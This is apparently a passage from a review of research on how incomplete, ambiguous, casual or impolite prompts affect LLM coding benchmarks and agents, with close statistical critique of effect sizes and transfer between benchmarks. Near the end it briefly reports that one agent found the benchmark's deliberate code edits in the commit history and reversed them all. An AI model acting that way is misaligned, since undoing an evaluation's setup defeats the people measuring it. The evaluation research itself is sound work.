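Missing information lowers scores on single functions, as it did with the student prompts. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval and MBPP descriptions to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. One MBPP task is to get "the n smallest items from a dataset". The incomplete version shortens this to "items from a dataset", and the ambiguous version changes it to "the smallest of a data group". The contradictory version keeps the request for the n smallest items and adds "but return one item only".

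Five researchers read all the rewrites and judged 85% to be natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw. The team edited the rest by hand until they passed. Seven models then wrote code from each version, and the code was run against the original tests. The table gives the average pass@1, calculated from the published scores.

| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
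| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

Incomplete descriptions lowered scores by 22 percentage points on HumanEval and 18 on MBPP. Relative to the original scores, the drop was larger on MBPP (42%) than on HumanEval (33%). Larbi and colleagues found that ambiguity did more harm than incompleteness on HumanEval and less on MBPP. They suggest that HumanEval problems need more reasoning, while MBPP problems depend on a few explicitly stated operations. But on MBPP the effects of ambiguity and incompleteness differ by only 1.3 points, or 0.6 without GPT-4.

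The size of these losses depends on what the rewrites removed. Nobody could know from "items from a dataset" that the function should return the n smallest, so a wrong answer there reveals little about the model. Scores on the contradictory descriptions are even harder to interpret, because a model that returns one item as instructed fails a test that expects n items. The low scores in that row therefore partly measure how often models followed the added instruction.

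### Adding detail step by step

*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) varied the amount of detail more gradually. Its method, PartialOrderEval, produces 41 prompts for every problem, from the function's first line alone to a full step-by-step description. GPT-4.1 wrote the full description from the reference solution, and a smaller model summarized it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words. Other prompts kept a random selection of the description's paragraphs or left out a block of sentences.

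The team applied this method to HumanEval and to two sets of 60 scientific programming problems in C++ from the ParEval benchmark. One set requires ordinary code and the other parallel code, which divides the work among several processor cores.

On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of the problems from the first line alone, 80% with 50-word summaries and 86% with 100-word summaries. More detail than that helped little, as the model solved 92% with 200 words and 86% with the full description. It solved 87% with HumanEval's own descriptions, so they already contain nearly all the detail this model can use.

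On the parallel problems, by contrast, the same model solved 48% from the first line, 80% with 200 words and 97% with the full description. It solved 67% with ParEval's own descriptions. On the ordinary C++ problems, the full description raised its score from 80% to 98%.

These gains do not mean that ParEval's descriptions omit requirements, because the full descriptions explain how to solve the problem as well as what the function must do. A user who could write them would need much less help from a model. The team also rewrote or regenerated 25 of the ParEval descriptions because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had not solved those problems reliably enough, so its near-perfect scores partly result from those revisions.

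As the summaries grew longer, more of them specified the inputs, outputs, edge cases and steps of the solution. Zi and colleagues suggest that users state these first, but the details appeared together, so the experiment can't show which helped. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026), a model improved prompts after failed attempts, and it most often added algorithmic detail (57% of cases). Users usually know what result they want, even when they don't know the algorithm.

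### When the missing fact is available elsewhere

Leaving out a fact does little harm if the model can find it elsewhere. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed one constraint from each description in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Ten models lost an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini, one of the two strongest, fell from 96.3% to 86.6% on HumanEval and from 52.5% to 48.5% on LiveCodeBench.

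The models' scores were lower to begin with on LiveCodeBench and so had less room to fall, but the relative loss was also smaller, at 4% compared with 16%. This is probably because LiveCodeBench often gives the same information several times, in the text, the input limits and the worked examples. One of its tasks is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. If the words "distinct positive" are missing, the example still shows that the answer for n = 5 and k = 4 is 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. A model can work out from this that the numbers must be positive and different.

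Akli and colleagues also argue that removing a constraint can help, because some constraints steer a model towards a memorized but wrong solution. On LiveCodeBench, the average model newly failed 39 tasks after the removal but newly solved 29. They cite 27 tasks that at least two models newly solved as evidence that the gains were systematic. But if each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 tasks, there would have been about 32 such tasks. The gains may therefore be the ordinary variation that any change to a prompt causes.

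A coding agent, unlike a model that only sees a prompt, can run the program to get the error message, check the installed versions, and read the documentation, the existing tests and the code that calls a function. In the shop example, the product page might have a line that shows "No reviews yet" when the rating is `None`. An agent that reads this line can repair the function correctly even from the formal report. But if no other code depends on the result for an empty list, the agent can't find out by searching whether the user wants 0 or `None`.

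Six of the seven models tested by Kim and colleagues took slightly more steps when given realistic requests, which suggests that they searched more, but the extra searching did not make up the loss. The loss could be larger in private projects, because the benchmark repositories are public and a model may remember facts about them that the request omits.

### Asking the user

When only the user knows the missing fact, the agent has to ask or guess. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested how much asking helps. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave agents the full issue, the short one, or the short one with the chance to ask questions. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user, answering from the full issue and replying that it didn't know if the issue did not contain an answer.

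Asking questions raised the resolution rate of all six models, by up to 74% relative to their rate with the short issue alone. No model matched its rate with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue rate, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which an agent can usually find out for itself. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks in which it obtained this information and 38% of the others. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The smaller gap is consistent with newer models being better at finding the relevant files in a repository. However, the models chose when to ask, so the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty.

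Agents may not ask for missing information. The models in *Ambig-SWE* began work without asking questions unless the prompt told them to ask. Most were also poor at telling complete issues from incomplete ones, and only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) did this well. The older models that Larbi and colleagues tested were also poor at telling clear descriptions from flawed ones. The best scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

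Asking about everything would waste the user's time, so in *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked for the most useful questions. Removing one to three kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues lowered the resolution rate of an open model, Seed OSS 36B, from 43.8% to 23.7%. Whether the issue still contained information about the error best predicted success, and expected behaviour was only about a third as important. This seems to conflict with RealSWE, but Kim and colleagues always kept error messages as part of the problem statement, so they never measured the effect of removing them. The confidence intervals in *Asking What Matters* also overlap, which leaves the ranking uncertain.

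The team then trained a small model to ask questions, rewarding it for seeking information that matters and that a user is likely to have. One of the paper's examples of a question few users could answer is "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" The agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with the small model's questions, about as many as with GPT-5's, but the user had to answer an average of only 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. A model with the full issue again simulated the user, so the results don't show how well real people would answer.

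For `average_rating`, it would be enough to ask what should happen when a product has no reviews. The shop's owner could answer without reading any code.

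## Whether robustness on one benchmark carries over to another

A style effect transfers if its size on one benchmark predicts its size on another benchmark or on a team's own code. A team that finds no style effect on SWE-bench Verified is assuming transfer if it concludes that its developers can write to a coding agent as casually as they like. To test this assumption, a researcher has to compare the sizes of the effects in the two settings, not just check whether both are statistically significant.

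### Testing the difference between two effects

Suppose casual wording changes a model's score by −1 percentage point on benchmark A and by −5 points on benchmark B, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The effect on A is half a standard error from zero (p ≈ 0.62), and the effect on B is two and a half (p ≈ 0.01). It is tempting to report that the model is robust on A but fragile on B. However, the two effects differ by only 4 points, and if the benchmarks share no tasks, the standard error of that difference is

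√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points.

The difference is 1.4 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.16). Casual wording might lower scores by up to 9.5 points more on B than on A, or by up to 1.5 points less.

It is just as wrong to infer from two nonsignificant effects that robustness carries over. If both confidence intervals are wide, the true effects could be −4 on one benchmark and +2 on the other.

Precise comparisons need many tasks. If rewording changes the outcome on 11% of tasks, as in the earlier examples, an experiment with one run per wording needs about 275 tasks for a standard error of 2 points and about 1,100 for a standard error of 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference between the effects of rewording on two benchmarks, a researcher would need a standard error of 1 point on each. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks and SWE-bench Pro has 731. Repeating the runs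 would reduce the number of tasks needed.

Transfer can also mean that the models that are most robust on one benchmark are the most robust on another. Noise hides this kind of transfer. The correlation a researcher observes between the two sets of effects is roughly

true correlation × √(a × b),

where a and b are the shares of the variation between models that are real on each benchmark. If half of the variation is noise on both, a perfect correlation looks like 0.5. Small numbers of models are another problem. With four models, two unrelated benchmarks would give identical rankings once in 24 times.

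### One change of wording on two benchmarks

None of the experiments described so far compares benchmarks for formality alone. The closest ones applied the same kind of change to the short functions in HumanEval and MBPP. NLPerturbator found the same average loss over all the edits on both benchmarks, but turning commands into questions lowered scores by about twice as many points on MBPP as on HumanEval, so the average effect carried over better than the effect of this edit. In ReDial, the AAVE rewrites lowered scores by about three times as many points on MBPP as on HumanEval, though perhaps not only because of the dialect.

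*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the ReCode experiments, which also applied the same edits to both benchmarks and reported the results for each separately. The experiments used older models, such as CodeGen and GPT-J, and the same strict worst-of-five score as Rabbi and colleagues. That score exaggerates the effect of wording, and the exaggeration can be larger on one benchmark than on another.

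Kim and colleagues found that style had no significant effect on coding agents, but their tables combine SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They report bug fixes and feature requests separately, which partly separates the benchmarks, since 86% of the tasks in Verified are bug fixes, compared with 57% in Pro. Readers can therefore at least check whether the effect of style carries over between the two types of task. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, casual style changed the resolution rate by −1.6 points on bug fixes and +1.6 on feature requests. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points for each change, so the difference of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 2.8 and could easily be due to chance.

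Even with separate results for Verified and Pro, the casual rewrite would not be exactly the same change in both. Kim and colleagues classed every problem statement in Pro as formal, but only 85% of those in Verified, so a casual rewrite changes less, on average, in Verified. Some tasks in Pro also come with an interface, which the agents received unchanged, so the casual versions of those tasks still included some formal text.

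### Rewriting the code instead of the request

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, report results for Verified and Pro separately, but they changed the code in the repository and left the request alone. Their 14 kinds of edit keep the program's behaviour the same, so the same tests still apply. One of them adds a block that never runs:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
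    if False:
        unused = 0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Other changes swap the two branches of an `if` statement or rename local variables to synonyms. Some add decoys, such as an unused variable containing a phrase from the issue, which turns up when the agent searches the code for that phrase.

The team used 28 tasks from Verified and 26 from Pro. They ran Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each with two scaffolds. The simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, runs a single agent, while OpenCode can pass work to subagents. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every task 20 times with the original code and once with each of 20 rewritten versions.

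The reason for using 20 versions applies equally to experiments on wording. Let σ² be the variance in success rate between versions, and ν the average variance between runs of the same version. If a researcher has R runs and uses K of them on each version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν) / R,

which is smallest when K = 1. A researcher who writes one casual version of a task and runs it 20 times learns a lot about that version but less about casual writing.

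Rewriting the code lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the 95% interval excluded zero in six. Opus had the largest loss, 6.7 points on Pro with mini-SWE agent, compared with 1.8 on Verified. Losses also varied by scaffold. On Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model, scaffold and repository together, and that a loss on one benchmark does not predict the loss on another.

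They also point out that no pairing of a model with a scaffold had a significant loss on both benchmarks. But if six significant results fell at random among the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, this would happen about 22% of the time, so it is little evidence either way.

The 4.9-point difference for Opus is more striking, but three of the 26 tasks account for about two-thirds of the loss on Pro. If those three had shown no loss, the average loss on Pro would have been about 2.2 points, close to the 1.8 on Verified. The published intervals cover only the variation between runs on the chosen tasks. Generalizing to the whole benchmark adds uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and losses this uneven imply a standard error of at least 2.3 points for Pro alone. The difference would then be statistically significant only if the standard error for Verified were below about 1 point.

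The rankings by robustness are uncertain for the same reason. With mini-SWE agent on Pro, the three models other than Opus lost only about 0.3 points on average, so their order means very little. The study gives good reason not to assume that robustness carries over, but it doesn't show how much robustness really differs between the two benchmarks.

Averaged over the four models, mini-SWE agent lost fewer points than OpenCode on both Verified (1.34 against 1.88) and Pro (1.88 against 3.65). The effect on cost was less consistent. Among successful runs, rewriting the code raised the cost for every model and scaffold on Verified, by 4% to 23%, but on Pro it clearly rose only with OpenCode.

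This is indirect evidence about casual requests, because an agent receives the request at the start but encounters rewritten code throughout its work. The decoys interfere with its searches, and in one case Opus got lost among several of them. In another case, the agent running MiniMax found the edits in the commit history and reversed them all. An agent has no comparable way to recover a formal version of a casual message.

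### A demanding simulated user

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conversations with a simulated user. It used 25 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro, SWE Atlas (refactoring tasks) and DeepSWE (long engineering tasks). The simulated user was a language model that could inspect the agent's work.

In the main version, the simulated user followed a persona called the "Expert Nitpicker", modelled on real coding sessions. This user wrote short, casual and direct messages, revealed the requirements gradually and criticized the results. The neutral version had the same tasks and tools, but its simulated user had only a generic instruction to give the requirements when the agent asked.

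| Model | Solved with neutral user | Solved with demanding user | Change | Exchanges per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 29.3% | 25.3% | −4.0 pp | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 29.3% | 22.7% | −6.7 pp | 3.6 → 6.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 20.0% | −5.3 pp | 4.0 → 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.3% | 14.7% | −2.7 pp | 3.3 → 6.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.3% | 14.7% | +1.3 pp | 2.4 → 3.0 |

Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points, so Opus solved five fewer with the demanding user. Even if those five were the only tasks whose outcome changed, McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.06. The evidence that the demanding user lowers scores is that four of the five models scored lower, and the differences between models may be noise.

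The two users also differ in much more than register. With the demanding user, the agent receives the requirements later and has to revise finished work, and four of the five models needed almost twice as many exchanges. GPT 5.5 assessed 287 failed attempts from the study, and in about a third of the causes it assigned, the agent forgot requirements it had received. In another 12%, the simulated user never mentioned the requirements. To isolate the effect of register, both users would have to reveal the same facts in the same order and differ only in phrasing.

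The study's result about the form of the task is clearer. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given the complete original instructions in one message, but only 26.7% in conversation with the demanding user. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 21.3% to 18.8%, and moved from last place among the five models to third. A model's score on complete instructions therefore predicted its performance with this user poorly, although Sonnet's score also had less room to fall.

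### Politeness as a warning

Research on politeness shows how easily people could draw a general rule from a small experiment. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and history. It varied the opening of each question, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly with very polite prompts, 82.2% with neutral ones and 84.8% with very rude ones.

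The paper reports a highly significant difference between very polite and very rude prompts, based on ten runs of each version. But all ten runs used the same 50 questions, so the 4-point difference amounts to two questions. If the same two questions changed in every run, a test that compares runs would give a tiny p-value, while McNemar's test on the questions would give p = 0.5. The result is good evidence that the gap would recur on these 50 questions, but very weak evidence about any others.

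*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of opening on 1,446 questions from six subjects. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and based its intervals on the variation between questions. Only four of 54 comparisons within a subject were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The direction also mostly reversed, with very rude prompts scoring lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in five.

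Tone may still have a small effect on some models. Across the three humanities subjects, Llama scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

In the first study, very rude prompts raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points compared with very polite ones, with a standard error of at least 2.8 points across questions. In the second, they lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 1 point. The second study doesn't quite refute the first, because the difference of about 5 points falls just short of significance and the models are different. But the first study was too small to support a general claim about tone.

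Neither study tested code. The openings also mix politeness with formality, since a rude one such as "Hey gofer, figure this out" is casual too.

### Different tasks, ceilings and floors

Style effects may differ between benchmarks because they contain different kinds of work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three measures: how widely each solution spreads across the repository, what share of its changed lines are additions, and how connected, frequently edited and complex the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these three. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mostly of bug reports from GitHub.

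The study did not test rewording, and its statistical procedure counts fairly small differences. But its description of the benchmarks suggests one reason wording could matter more on some than on others. FEA-Bench, unlike FeatBench, gives the agent the names and inputs of the functions it has to write. A vague phrase in a casual request would probably do less harm when the agent also has that information.

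The difficulty of the tasks affects the measured loss even if a model is equally sensitive to wording everywhere. Suppose casual wording lowers the odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, by 20% on every task:

| Score with formal wording | Score with casual wording | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.8% | −1.2 pp |
| 50% | 44.4% | −5.6 pp |
| 5% | 4.0% | −1.0 pp |

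A model looks robust both on a benchmark where it solves almost everything and on one where it solves almost nothing. Measuring the loss as a share of the original score gives a different pattern, with losses of about 1%, 11% and 19%. The choice of scale can even change which benchmark shows the larger loss. In the experiments by Larbi and colleagues, incomplete descriptions lowered the score by more points on HumanEval but by a larger share on MBPP.

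The table assumes that all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard for the model. But a model could also score 50% by always solving half the tasks and never solving the other half. A modest change in the odds of solving each task would then barely change the score, so the effect depends more on how many tasks have intermediate success rates than on the total score.

Solve rates in *A Jagged Frontier* started fairly close to the maximum, because the team chose tasks that Opus had already solved. With mini-SWE agent, the four models solved an average of 89% of tasks on Verified and 76% on Pro before the code changed. A model that solves a task in all 20 runs can't improve on it, so the models had less room to improve on Verified than on Pro.

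When Kim and colleagues considered adding DeepSWE to their benchmark, they found that only 19 of its 113 tasks contained all the kinds of information they needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19, even with the original descriptions. Casual versions could not have lowered that score, so the model would have appeared perfectly robust on these tasks. Kimi K2.6 also scored low in the experiment with simulated users, solving 10 of the 75 tasks with the neutral user, so its score had much less room to fall than the stronger models' scores.

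### Tasks the model may remember

A model that saw a task and its solution in training may recognise the task however casually someone describes it. Kim and colleagues kept error messages and file paths unchanged to preserve information, but these details also make a public task easier to recognise. If a model remembers the solutions to 30% of a benchmark's tasks, and casual wording lowers its success rate on the others by 5 points, it would lose 3.5 points across the benchmark but 5 on a private project.

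Memorisation can also make a style effect look larger, as it may have done in ReDial, if the model can recall a task only from its original wording. Using a formal rewrite as the baseline instead of the original reduces this overestimate, but doesn't help when the model can identify the task from a file path.

Memorization is a concern for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. On such a problem, a model that has memorized the original patch could pass while a model that correctly follows the issue fails. But a model that has seen a problem can't necessarily reproduce its solution, so we can't tell from the audit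 how much memorization affected any experiment on style.

A researcher could check for memorization by measuring the effect of style separately on tasks published before and after a model's training data ends. If casual wording lowered scores more on the newer tasks, memorization would be a likely reason for the apparent robustness on the older ones. The two groups would need to be similar in difficulty, because the same pattern could appear if the older tasks were so easy that the model solved nearly all of them in either style.
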